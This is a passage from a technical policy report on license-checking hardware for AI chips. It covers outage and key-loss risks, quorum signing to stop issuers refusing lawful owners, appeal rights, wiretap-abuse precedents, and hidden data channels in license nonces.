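If the issuer goes offline on Monday morning and returns on Friday morning, seven-day licenses would keep a running data center working throughout. But if the site loses power for one minute on Tuesday morning, every chip restarts with an allowance of zero and sits idle until Friday, even though it had more than five days of licensed work left. A storm or flood could easily cause both failures, so designers shouldn't treat them as independent.

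Routine restarts cause a smaller version of the same problem. If each chip restarts once a year on average, the first restart in a fleet of 10,000 will come about an hour into an outage. Over 6.5 days, about 180 chips would restart and fail to come back. The owner could keep a few hundred licensed spares running and postpone planned maintenance, but a training run with no spares would stop on the first day.

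Issuing new licenses after the outage causes another delay. This data center normally needs about 2,300 signatures a second for renewals. After a full restart, all 100 million blocks need a license at once, and an issuer with capacity only for the normal load would take 12 hours to sign them. Finishing in ten minutes would require about 170,000 signatures a second. Alternatively, the issuer could sign one message covering all of a chip's nonces, with a short proof for each block that its nonce is included. That would cut the number of signatures by a factor of 10,000 but add work to each block's check.

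Several changes to the chip or the site would reduce the danger of a restart:

| Remedy | What it does for the owner | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standby power for the allowance counters | Preserves the allowance while the battery lasts | A second power supply to every block; a stolen chip keeps its allowance too |
| Allowance recorded in permanent memory | Preserves the allowance through any power cut | Memory that can fill up or wear out; a stolen chip keeps its allowance too |
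| A fixed number of emergency starts | Lets a chip run briefly without a license | Ten one-day starts would also give a thief ten days |
| Licenses signed in advance | Lets the owner load one from storage | The issuer can't withdraw them |
| Licenses with an end date | Lets the owner reload the same license after a restart | A protected clock that keeps correct time without outside power |
| An emergency signing device at the site | Answers new nonces up to a set limit | A valuable target for theft, and a second key that every block must recognize |

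The issuer can't sign licenses in advance for blocks that use random nonces, but it could for blocks that use an ID and a running count, because it can predict their next nonces. It could then give the owner a sealed reserve of, say, five licenses per block. Petrie doesn't discuss this use. The reserve would help only if every block on the chip accepted licenses signed in advance, which conflicts with Petrie's advice to mix block types.

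Restarts are even more of a problem for Petrie's block without cryptography, because each license uses up part of a stored secret. The design allows for roughly 100 licenses over five years. Sixty monthly renewals would leave 40 for restarts, or eight a year. An owner who restarted more often would weaken the lock without doing anything wrong.

The on-site signing device requires the smallest change to the chip, because each block needs only one more public key. Its limit should match the length of the outage that the owner needs to survive. With a limit of seven days' work per chip, someone who stole the device and all 10,000 chips could run 70,000 chip-days of work. Keeping the device in a separate building would reduce that risk, but the link between the buildings would have to keep working during a power cut.

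### Expired certificates

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, and it normally has an expiry date. Overlooked expiry dates have already caused working equipment to stop everywhere at once, which is the kind of failure that worries chip owners.

On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries failed within hours of each other. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) gave an initial analysis that the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of the core network software Ericsson supplied. In Japan, SoftBank lost its nationwide 4G service for 4 hours and 25 minutes. Its packet switches in Tokyo and Osaka all failed together because they ran the same software, so having two sites gave no protection. The software had run for nine months without trouble. SoftBank recovered by returning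 to an older version.

In Britain, the O2 network took much longer to recover than SoftBank's. Ofcom, the telecommunications regulator, reported in *O2 network outage* that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. The BBC's *O2 4G data network restored after day-long outage* reported that 3G data returned on Thursday evening and 4G early on Friday. The difference between SoftBank and O2 suggests that an owner can't infer the length of an outage from its cause.

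This problem with restarting has also occurred in practice. At 6:57 UTC on May 9, 2023, a root certificate expired that several models of Cisco's vEdge routers depended on. Cisco's support guide told customers not to restart the routers, because running ones could keep passing traffic until a timer ran out, while restarted ones could not reconnect. To recover a restarted router, someone had to reach it through a separate management connection and set its clock back to before the expiry. Cisco published corrected software but was still revising some upgrade instructions four days later. In the guide's sample output, the router's own certificate is valid until 2038 even though its status is "expired", so an owner who checked only the certificates on the devices would have missed the problem.

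Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio streaming devices failed in a similar way on March 9, 2025. PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025) attributed the failure to an expired Google certificate authority, which issued the certificates the devices used to prove their identity. Newer models seemed unaffected, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can't Cast in 'Untrusted' outage* (2025). Many owners tried a factory reset, which Cluley's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) described as the typical user's first response to a broken device.

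Resetting a device slowed its recovery. Google (2025) began releasing a fix on March 13 and expected it to reach all devices the next day, five days after the failure. People who had reset their devices needed a separate app update, which took until March 20 to reach everyone. Some of them got their devices working sooner by setting their phones' clocks back.

A seven-day license renewed every 12 hours would last through an outage as long as O2's or the main five-day Chromecast failure, but not through the 11 days that some Chromecast owners waited. A one-day license would expire in all three cases.

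Petrie's blocks avoid part of this risk because they store a bare public key, which doesn't expire, and count operations instead of reading a clock. But certificates could still expire on the issuer's servers, on the connection to the data center or in the firmware that collects the nonces. FlexHEG is more exposed because it would use a clock and could require regular firmware updates. If every chip had the same update deadline, one late release could stop them all. Staggered deadlines would at least limit how many chips stop on the first day.

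Ignoring the end date is sometimes the right remedy. Cisco said in a notice about another kind of device certificate that it had changed its software to accept genuine certificates even after they expired. That is reasonable for a certificate that only proves who made a device, but a license has to expire for the issuer to have any control. For the same reason, a licensed chip can't let its owner set the clock back, which was the improvised fix that worked for Cisco routers and some Chromecasts.

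### Destroyed signing keys

Petrie's design wires the issuer's public key into each block during manufacture, partly to prevent someone from configuring the chip with the wrong key later. Nobody can then replace the key. If the issuer loses the matching private key, no one can sign another license that the blocks will accept, so emergency delivery would not help. Each chip would stop working permanently once its allowance ended or it restarted. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, a data center with 10,000 of them would lose $300 million of hardware.

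Petrie recommends several encrypted backups in different places, certified hardware security modules (devices that store keys and sign with them internally) and strict physical access controls. If each copy has a 1% chance of destruction during the chips' working life, the chance of losing all three of three independent copies is one in a million. But if each copy also has a 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 3%. Backups also fail together if they share a software fault, an administrator or a password that nobody can recover. If a quorum has to sign, the backups must preserve enough members' keys to form one.

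Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from any one loss. Petrie suggests this as a defense against theft, but it would also help if a key were destroyed. With ten batches, each loss would disable a tenth as many chips, but the issuer would have ten keys to lose, so the average number of disabled chips would stay the same. Owners would still benefit, because a single accident would be less likely to shut down a whole data center, provided it has chips from several batches.

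A reserve key could keep chips running if the issuer's main key is destroyed. The manufacturer would wire two public keys into every license-checking block, which would accept licenses signed with either matching private key. The issuer would keep the second private key offline for emergencies. Because the public keys are wired in, nobody could revoke a stolen reserve key, so it would need at least as much protection as the main one.

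With blocks that count licenses, the issuer could also sign five years of daily licenses in advance and leave them with an independent custodian, who would release them only if the key were lost. At 64 bytes per license, the archive would take about 1.2 GB per chip. Anyone who stole it could run those chips for the full five years.

Petrie and Aarne describe FlexHEG firmware updates that change the list of authorized signers, which would let the remaining key holders replace a lost key. This works only while enough of them can still approve an update, so they should replace each lost key promptly.

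### Halting, slowing or permanently disabling a chip

When a license runs out, the chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. Ma, Forzani and colleagues criticize full shutdown as a single point of failure that also disrupts harmless work. Their memory-based slowdown has several adjustable levels. At 20% of normal speed, a chip would do one day's work during a five-day outage instead of none. A company could use that capacity to keep its most important services running.

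The slowdown would not affect all work equally. In the simulations, cutting the usable part of a shared memory cache to one-eighth reduced performance by 80% while a model was processing its input, but by only 3% while it was generating an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond had almost exactly the opposite effect. A designer who promises owners a certain minimum speed would have to test it on both kinds of work. The changes take effect quickly. The slowest needed about 80,000 clock cycles to settle, or 57 microseconds at the simulated chip's speed. (The paper prints 50 milliseconds, which doesn't match its own clock rate.)

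When a single chip has a fault, slowing it can be worse than halting it. Chips that train a model together often have to wait for the slowest one, so one chip at 20% speed could hold back thousands. Monitoring software would detect a halted chip at once and could replace it with a spare. A slowed chip should therefore report its state clearly to the owner.

A slow mode that needs no license also permanently weakens enforcement, since five stolen chips at 20% speed could do roughly the work of one at full speed. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar fallback that nobody could revoke for flexHEG. They find the right level hard to choose, because a generous one limits what the authority can prevent and a very low one is nearly worthless to the owner. The authority also could not fix a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation.

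Permanent disabling is meant as a response to physical tampering, not to a missing license. Petrie and Aarne list three methods: charged capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, antifuses spread across the chip that break its configuration, and a reactive material that burns critical components.

The sensors could include a conductive mesh around the enclosure and detectors for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting each sensor trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. However, each added sensor then adds its own false alarms. If a chip has 20 sensors and each gives one false alarm in 10,000 years, a fleet of 10,000 chips would lose 20 chips a year, worth $600,000 at the price assumed above. If 72 chips shared an enclosure with the same 20 sensors, the average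 yearly loss would be the same, but each false alarm would destroy about $2.2 million of hardware.

Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree would prevent many of these losses, although a fire or power surge might set off both, and a real attack might set off only one. A two-stage response would be safer for the owner. The first alarm would erase the secret keys and halt the chip until someone inspected it, and the chip would be destroyed only if an intrusion was confirmed. But the delay would give a skilled attacker more time.

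Where inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough. It shows if someone has opened it but doesn't destroy anything, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

Petrie and colleagues make permanent disabling optional. To protect owners, the tamper system would also be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A stolen signing key or a malicious firmware update might still halt a flexHEG chip, but it could not activate the self-destruct mechanism. This separation doesn't protect against a faulty sensor or an insider with physical access, and it leaves open what happens if the battery that powers the sensors runs down during a long power cut. If the system treats a dead battery as an attack, a blackout could destroy chips that a simple license check would only have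 stopped.

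## Limiting the issuer's power to shut out a lawful user

An issuer can stop a lawful owner's chips by refusing to sign a license, even when its keys, servers and connections all work. It might refuse in order to favor a competitor or put pressure on the owner's country. An honest issuer can also be made to refuse, if a government orders it to or an insider takes over its approvals. A reserve of licenses only delays the shutdown, since the same issuer has to refill it.

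Petrie's design does not specify who approves licenses, but Petrie mentions domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as options. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents after their release, places authority over the chips with whoever holds the key that signs licenses. The holder could be a regulator, an escrow holder or a group of representatives. A chip owner's protection then depends on what the key holders may refuse and who can overrule them.

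### General rules and individual licenses

An authority can restrict chips through rules or licenses. A rule in the chip's firmware, such as a limit on the size of training runs, applies to every owner. A license goes to one chip, so the issuer can refuse one owner while granting licenses to everyone else. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever sets general rules can't easily use them against a particular owner. They class licenses as discretionary because the issuer can refuse one for reasons the chip can't detect, such as a failed audit.

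An issuer's power to shut out a user also depends on how rules or licenses are delivered. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, envisaged rules that several parties would sign and broadcast to all chips, with no central registry of chips. An authority would gain little by withholding such a broadcast from one owner, because any other owner could pass on a copy. A license tied to a nonce can't be shared this way because it works in only one block.

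An issuer that tried to harm one company through a general rule would also stop other companies' chips, and those companies would complain. The issuer can avoid this by wording the rule so that it mostly affects its target. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that states could write a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival. Before approving a rule, a reviewer should estimate whose chips it would affect. If 90% of them belong to one owner, the rule works much like refusing that owner a license.

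General rules can't deal with theft, however, because a chip can't detect a change of owner. O'Gara and colleagues see a use for licenses when a company exports chips to countries where theft or re-export is likely. Aarne and Petrie add that licenses could also help when a government reports some of its chips missing. If the issuer can show it has refused licenses for those chips, other governments have less reason to suspect a secret data center.

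Both uses need only a short list of grounds for refusal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority with much wider power, which could approve or deny renewals based on current risk levels, legal status or compliance with safety protocols. An owner can prove compliance, but current risk may depend entirely on what other people do, so an issuer could cite it to refuse almost anyone. If a general danger justifies a pause, a rule that stops every comparable chip would be harder to misuse than refusals aimed at individual owners.

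### How many signers can block an owner

Splitting signing power among several parties can make selective refusal much harder, depending on how many of them must sign. Suppose n parties each hold one key and a license needs k signatures. Blocking an owner then takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves fewer than k willing signers. Losing n − k + 1 keys likewise ends licensing for everyone. A thief needs k keys to sign licenses.

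| Signing arrangement | Refusals that block an owner | Stolen keys that unlock chips | Lost keys that end licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All of n | 1 | n | 1 |
| k of n | n − k + 1 | k | n − k + 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any one of n | n | 1 | n |

When three of five signers must sign each license, two hostile ones can't block an owner, because the other three can still sign. Three signers can block an owner by refusing, a thief who steals three keys can unlock chips, and if three keys are lost, no one can issue licenses. Lost keys and refusals count together, so if one key is lost, two refusals are enough to block an owner.

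The number of refusals needed to block an owner and the number of thefts needed to unlock chips always add up to n + 1, so with five signers, any change to k that makes one harder makes the other easier. Adding signers can make both harder. A 4-of-7 arrangement, for example, requires four refusals to block an owner and four thefts to unlock chips.

If, for illustration, each signer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a particular owner in a given year and a 1% chance of having its key stolen, then an owner who depends on a single signer has a 10% chance of being blocked. That chance rises to 41% if five signers must all approve, but falls to 0.9% if any three of the five are enough, and to one in 100,000 if any one is enough. The chance that thieves can unlock chips is 1% with a single signer, about one in 100,000 if three of five must sign, and 4.9% if any one of five can.

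If chips stop by default unless they receive a new license, a rule about who must approve revocations does not protect the owner, because nobody has to sign a revocation to stop a chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends such a rule, under which several countries would have to approve a revocation. If five governments must all sign each license, any one of them can shut out the owner by refusing. All five would have to refuse if the chip accepted a license from any one of them, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for a group of major states. The drawback is that each government could then license its own dangerous projects. Petrie and colleagues also mention the reverse arrangement, in which all or most governments must sign, as a form of international accountability.

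Ansari found that researchers had proposed sharing the power to disable chips among jurisdictions, but had not designed such a system in detail. Who holds that power affects whether anyone will buy the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites researcher Lennart Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could significantly deter even allies from using governed chips.

The arithmetic holds only if the signers are independent. If three of the five are agencies or companies in one country, that country's government can block an owner by ordering all three to refuse. No government should be able to compel n − k + 1 of the signers. Control over the hardware also matters. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one group of states build the guarantee processors for a rival group's chips, because the builders could hide flaws in the license mechanism and use them to restrict those chips.

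Petrie recommends a quorum as a defense against key theft but leaves multi-party approval of chip use to future work. Such approval could use a threshold signature, in which the signers jointly produce a single signature that each block checks against one public key. The chip needs no change, but the signature doesn't show who took part, so the signers would have to record that separately. Alternatively, each block could check three individual signatures. For a data center with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip, this would raise the license data from 6.4 GB to 19.2 GB per renewal.

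With either method, the owner must be able to contact each signer directly, because an office that collects all the signatures could block an owner by itself, whatever the quorum. Giving different blocks on a chip to different issuers would not create a quorum, because the lawful owner needs practically all the blocks to work and any one issuer could stop the chip.

### Safeguards in the flexHEG proposal

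FlexHEG's designers separate the power to change the rules from the power to keep the current ones in force. Suppose five states are approvers, meaning every guarantee processor recognizes their keys. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all five must sign a new set of rules, so four states can't impose a restriction on the fifth. As a result, new rules come slowly and only when even the least worried approver agrees to them. A group of smaller states could share one approver's seat.

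The rules expire at regular intervals, along with the firmware that contains them. If every renewal needed all five signatures, one state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands, and every chip would lock at the deadline. Aarne and Petrie consider this especially dangerous if a state has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could then disable everyone else's. They would let a majority extend the existing rules, so with five approvers, the chips would stop only if at least three refused to sign.

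States could still collude. With only three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third, although the halt would also affect their own chips unless they had a way around it. If a single signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. Chips could report which version they are running, but a government could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest signing devices that number everything they sign, so that an approver can't secretly sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

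Alternatively, new rules could require k of n votes to pass. A state would then need n − k + 1 votes to block a rule on its own. (Aarne and Petrie say n − k, but that would leave the other states with the k votes they need.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against them. An owner whose government has no veto would have to rely on other governments to object.

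If a chip's rules expire, baseline rules would let it fall back to a restricted mode instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie compare these baseline rules to a bill of rights. One version would allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, since malicious users could probably get that much computing power elsewhere. If the limit were 64 chips, an owner could divide a 10,000-chip data center into 156 groups. Each group could serve customers with a model that fits on 64 chips, but the groups could not train a large model together.

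Because the baseline rules can't be revoked, the authority could not reliably fix a bug in them. Aarne and Petrie also expect the rules to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware. Until a manufacturer demonstrates working baseline rules, a buyer should assume that being refused a license would stop all use of the chip.

The authorities could also sign particular workloads as permanently allowed, such as a common scientific simulation or a specific AI model run with specific safeguards. A hospital that relied on an approved model could keep using it even if an issuer refused to renew the hospital's license, but a new version would need a new approval. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, with enough approvals, most chips that only run finished models could operate without a license.

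This protection is strong because the authorities can't withdraw it, but that is also its main risk, since people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. Petrie and colleagues add that states could undermine the shared rules if each could approve its own workloads. Requiring the same kind of quorum for approvals as for new rules would reduce that risk, but an unpopular owner might then never get its workload approved.

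Limits on future rules would protect owners from powers the authority might gain later. The simplest is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Designers could do this by making every update optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. However, the authority then couldn't force a security fix or respond to a newly discovered danger. More precise limits are hard to write. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can express a principle such as "do not disadvantage particular states" in terms a chip could check.

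Davidad wants the update rules themselves to be changeable, with "a quorum to change the quorum". This would let a system that starts under one country's control become international without new hardware. But if three of five signers can change the membership, they can also expel the other two and then refuse licenses freely. Changes to the quorum should need at least as many signatures as the most restrictive new rule.

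Location checks are another way to shut out one owner. A chip may have to contact a trusted server, called a landmark, and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. If the request identifies the chip, whoever runs the landmark can disable that chip by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making requests anonymous, so that the operator can't tell whose request it is answering or ignoring.

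They also acknowledge that the authority could refuse to answer any chip that doesn't identify itself. Accepting landmarks from several states would help, because one willing state would be enough. Davidad's one-way satellite signal requires no request from the chip, and a broadcast is hard to withhold from one receiver. But an authority that can declare a whole area off limits can still target an owner who has the only data center there.

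The last safeguard is proof of which licenses the issuer has signed. A license itself proves that someone issued it, but proving that no license exists is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think that, for firmware updates, this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. Governments would want proof that no license exists for missing chips. A lawful owner needs something easier to prove, which is that the issuer approved other owners in the same position. If the issuer had to publish a summary of each decision with the rule it applied, a refused owner could find those cases without learning the other owners' names.

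### Licenses the issuer can't trace to an owner

An issuer can't single out an owner if it doesn't know whose license it is signing. The random nonces in Petrie's main design don't identify the chip, but the issuer normally knows who sent them. Requests from Petrie's alternative blocks reveal more because each includes the block's ID.

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum described in 1982, let an issuer sign a license without seeing it or being able to recognize it later. The owner disguises a message, the issuer signs the disguised version, and the owner removes the disguise to leave a valid signature on the original. In the RSA version, the issuer's public key includes a number e and its private key a number d, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. To get a signature on m, the owner picks a random number r and sends m·rᵉ. The issuer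 raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. The owner then divides by r to get mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m.

The issuer can't read what it signs, so it can't check how much work the license grants, and each signing key would have to stand for a fixed amount. Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures, which are harder to blind, so a designer would probably use another algorithm and have to recalculate the size of the circuit.

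If the issuer signs every anonymous request, it can't refuse a particular owner without stopping everyone at once. It can't single out a stolen chip either, which defeats the main purpose of the license.

A quota would recover part of the protection against theft. An owner with 10,000 registered chips could buy 10,000 blind-signed tokens a week and later exchange each one anonymously for a one-week license for one chip. The issuer would keep a list of used tokens so that no one could use one twice. Someone who stole 100 chips would have no tokens for them. But an owner who had secretly sold 100 chips to a smuggler could keep buying the full quota and give the smuggler the 100 spare tokens each week, so the scheme would do little against smuggling with an insider's help.

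The issuer could still refuse to sell tokens to a particular owner. An owner with a thirteen-week supply of tokens could keep using its chips for that long after a refusal. The exchange would have to be anonymous in practice as well. If only one company in a country owns 10,000 chips, a burst of 10,000 requests from that country identifies it. Large owners would need to spread their requests over time and send them through an independent relay.

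### Notice, reasons and appeal

Where the issuer knows who owns the chips, the law has to limit when it can refuse a license. The published rules should list the permitted grounds. A refusal should be signed, cite a rule, and give the facts in enough detail for the owner to dispute them. It should arrive well before the current license ends. Someone independent of the issuer should hear the appeal, and the chips should keep running until that person decides.

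Later compensation can't easily make up for wrongly shutting off a company's chips. At an assumed rental value of $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 idle chips cost their owner $480,000 a day. If an appeal took 90 days to succeed, the owner would have lost about $43 million by then, and a small company might not survive long enough to be compensated.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act already limits an agency's power to withdraw ordinary government licenses. The agency must normally give written notice and a chance to comply first, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent public safety. If the holder of a license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old license remains valid until the agency decides. However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from these provisions, and export control is a likely legal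 basis for chip licenses. A law requiring license-checking hardware would need to restore these protections explicitly and extend them to private issuers, which the Administrative Procedure Act generally doesn't cover.

A chip that needs a signed license will stop without one, even if its owner has a legal right to keep using it. A law can treat an agency's silence as approval of an ordinary permit, but that wouldn't give the chip the signature it needs. If notice takes 30 days and an appeal takes 90, an owner with weekly licenses would need about 17 renewals from the issuer it is in dispute with. A court could order the issuer to sign, but only if it has jurisdiction over the issuer. If a license needs signatures from three of five signers, each in a different country, the owner's home court could compel one signature, and the owner would still need two more.

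An appeals body could hold its own key to help license chips when the ordinary signers refuse a lawful owner. If that key alone could license chips, anyone who stole it could unlock them all. A safer rule would require signatures from either three of the five ordinary signers or the appeals body and any one of them. Blocking an owner would then take refusals from the appeals body and three signers, or from all five signers. However, a thief would need only two keys instead of three if one was the appeals key. To limit the damage, chips could accept only short licenses when the appeals key replaces two of the ordinary signatures.

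Stolen chips need a faster procedure. An issuer with evidence of theft could stop renewing the license at once, provided that the owner could get a hearing within five days. A running chip with a seven-day license renewed every 12 hours would have at least 6.5 days left, so a wrongly accused owner could win before the chip halted. An owner who wanted to keep the license during a longer appeal could be required to say where the chips are and let an inspector see them. Smugglers are unlikely to accept that condition, which a lawful data center can usually meet.

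### When outsiders used official access

Quorums and appeal rights restrain the people meant to control the hardware. Telephone networks are evidence of what happens when others gain control of access built for officials.

The clearest case is from Greece, where intruders used the wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs how they did it. Ericsson's switches used two programs for court-ordered wiretaps. One copied the calls, and the other, an optional management program, recorded each authorized request so that an auditor could compare the requests with the taps actually running. An upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying program even though Vodafone had not bought the management program.

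The intruders added their own software in August 2004 and used the copying function directly. Vodafone noticed only in January 2005, after an update to the rogue software stopped some text messages from arriving. Removing the software in March probably alerted the intruders. Vodafone later erased access logs during a server upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, but when Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote, nobody had established who was responsible.

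In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reported two experts' reactions to the Vodafone case. Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, took it as evidence that built-in interception functions invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed and emphasized logging and procedure, which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone.

An AI chip manufacturer might install license checks in every chip but activate them only in some countries. Chips elsewhere would then contain a dormant function that could stop them, and their owners might have no tools to monitor it, much like Vodafone with its dormant wiretapping function. The manufacturer should either disable the function permanently or supply the audit tools with it. Owners can also compare every halt with the issuer's signed refusals, just as a phone company can compare active taps with wiretap requests. Those records should stay on a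 separate computer for longer than any appeal could last.

The Greek intruders, however, needed switches that could copy conversations and whose software could be changed while it ran. A security block in fixed circuitry is designed to have neither feature. A flexHEG guarantee processor is much more like the Greek switches, although its updates need the approvers' signatures.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions into U.S. telephone companies are a larger example but less conclusive evidence. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the U.S. cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that the hackers had accessed the systems phone companies use for court-ordered tracking. This shows that official access systems are valuable targets, but not that the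 hackers got in through them. According to Fortune (2024), officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to Americans' information, beyond the court-order systems.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the hack breached at least nine companies. A report for CISA had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks, but the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security. Whether or not publication would have prevented the intrusions, owners whose chips depend on an issuer have good reason to demand access to its security audits.

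Attackers can also breach the issuer's own systems. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported a breach of the networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, which contained surveillance data and personal details about people under investigation. An issuer's records would also be sensitive, because they would show who owns which chips and how often they renew. An intruder who could edit the issuer's list of refused owners could stop a company's chips without stealing a signing key. A quorum protects against this only if each signer keeps its own list. If all five signers rely on one shared database, a single false entry could make them all refuse the company.

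## Preventing license messages from carrying hidden data

License requests leave the data center regularly, and the issuer or an intruder in its systems can record every one. If someone has tampered with the circuit that writes the requests, it could put the owner's data in them, making them a hidden channel. The owner couldn't detect this by reading the requests, because well-encrypted data looks exactly like the random nonce in a normal request.

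### How the problem arose in arms control

Cryptographers met this problem while planning how to count missiles. In 1978, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that such signatures could also carry information that nobody could detect.

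ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) links the plan to SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty. The United States would have moved 100 missiles and a number of dummy loads among 1,000 launch sites so that a surprise attack could not destroy all the missiles. A sealed unit at each site would have reported either "missile" or "no missile". Soviet engineers were to build the unit's cryptographic module, and Simmons saw that they could choose an algorithm that would also reveal the unit's location. The National Security Agency agreed that the leak was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States eventually dropped the plan because of its cost.

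Some of these details are uncertain, though the cryptographic flaw is the same whichever missile was involved. A reader of the blog pointed out that SALT II did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the later MX. Simmons wrote a fuller account about 20 years after the events, using old notes that he could no longer fully follow.

Ten hidden bits would have been enough to reveal a sensor's location, because ten bits can identify one silo among 1,000. At one hidden bit per message, the sensor could have revealed its location in ten messages. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues also point out that slow channels can reveal a location over time.

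Simmons presented the problem publicly in 1983 as a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything, so they hide an escape plan in the part of each message that proves who wrote it. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the story a ruse to interest academics in treaty verification, which was then classified. With license-checking hardware, the chip's owner is the warden, and the prisoners are a tampered circuit inside the data center and an accomplice outside who reads its messages.

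In the simplest example from Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), every message has two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. A warden who checks the text finds nothing wrong, but the sender's accomplice learns one bit from which version arrived. More generally, a message with r bits of authentication can hide up to r bits, and each hidden bit makes the authentication one bit weaker.

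Nonces involve a similar tradeoff, because 128 random bits are far more than a chip needs to prevent replay. Suppose a tampered block filled 40 of them with stolen data. With the other 88 bits random, the chance of matching one of Petrie's 36 trillion past licenses would be about one in nine trillion. License checks would still work normally, so they wouldn't reveal the theft.

### Why the owner can't just inspect the nonces

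A good cipher produces output that nobody without the key can distinguish from random bits. Statistical tests can therefore detect a broken random number generator, such as one that produces too many zeros, but they can't detect encrypted data. An owner could test a million nonces, find no pattern and still not know whether they contained secrets.

Taking a chip apart might reveal the tampering but not what data the chip had leaked. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, 2015) describes earlier research on tampered systems that contain only the attacker's public key. Reading the hidden data requires the matching private key, which was never in the device.

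Random nonces also make non-interference harder to test on a finished chip, because an engineer can fix the random values in a simulator but not the output of a real ring oscillator.

A tampered block can leak only the data that reaches it, so wiring the chip to keep sensitive data away from the block is a separate defense. The remedies below are for cases where that wiring has failed. Encrypting the connection to the issuer is a simple first step that hides the nonces from outsiders, but the issuer can still read them.

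### How much data could leave

A chip with 1,000 blocks sends 16 kB per renewal, so 100,000 such chips renewing twice a day would send 3.2 GB a day. If every bit were stolen data, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 312 days. That is 20 times as fast as in the earlier example of 10,000 chips renewing once a day.

Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kB but doesn't show the calculation. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10 kB would cover 625 blocks. The paper's estimate of past licenses assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, so 10 kB is probably a rounded figure for 1,000 blocks. The paper also discusses chips with 10,000 blocks, which would send 16 times the 10 kB estimate.

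| Blocks per chip | Data per chip each round | 100,000 chips, twice a day | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 10 kB | 2 GB a day | 500 days |
| 1,000 | 16 kB | 3.2 GB a day | 312 days |
| 10,000 | 160 kB | 32 GB a day | 31 days |

These are the fastest possible rates, since they assume that someone has tampered with every block, that the chips divide the model without overlap, and that the accomplice receives every message. Stealing a whole model this way would be difficult, but a month is short enough to worry about.

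Small secrets are much easier to steal, since two nonces can hold a 256-bit encryption key. Even if each nonce hid only one bit, a chip with 1,000 blocks could send nearly four such keys in one round. Someone who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the key to read it. Limiting the volume of data is therefore not enough, and the owner needs a way to control what the nonces contain.

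### Three ways to control the content

All three remedies work best with a gateway, a computer that the owner controls and that relays messages between the chips and the issuer. The owner should buy the gateway and the chips from different suppliers, so that one dishonest manufacturer can't tamper with both.

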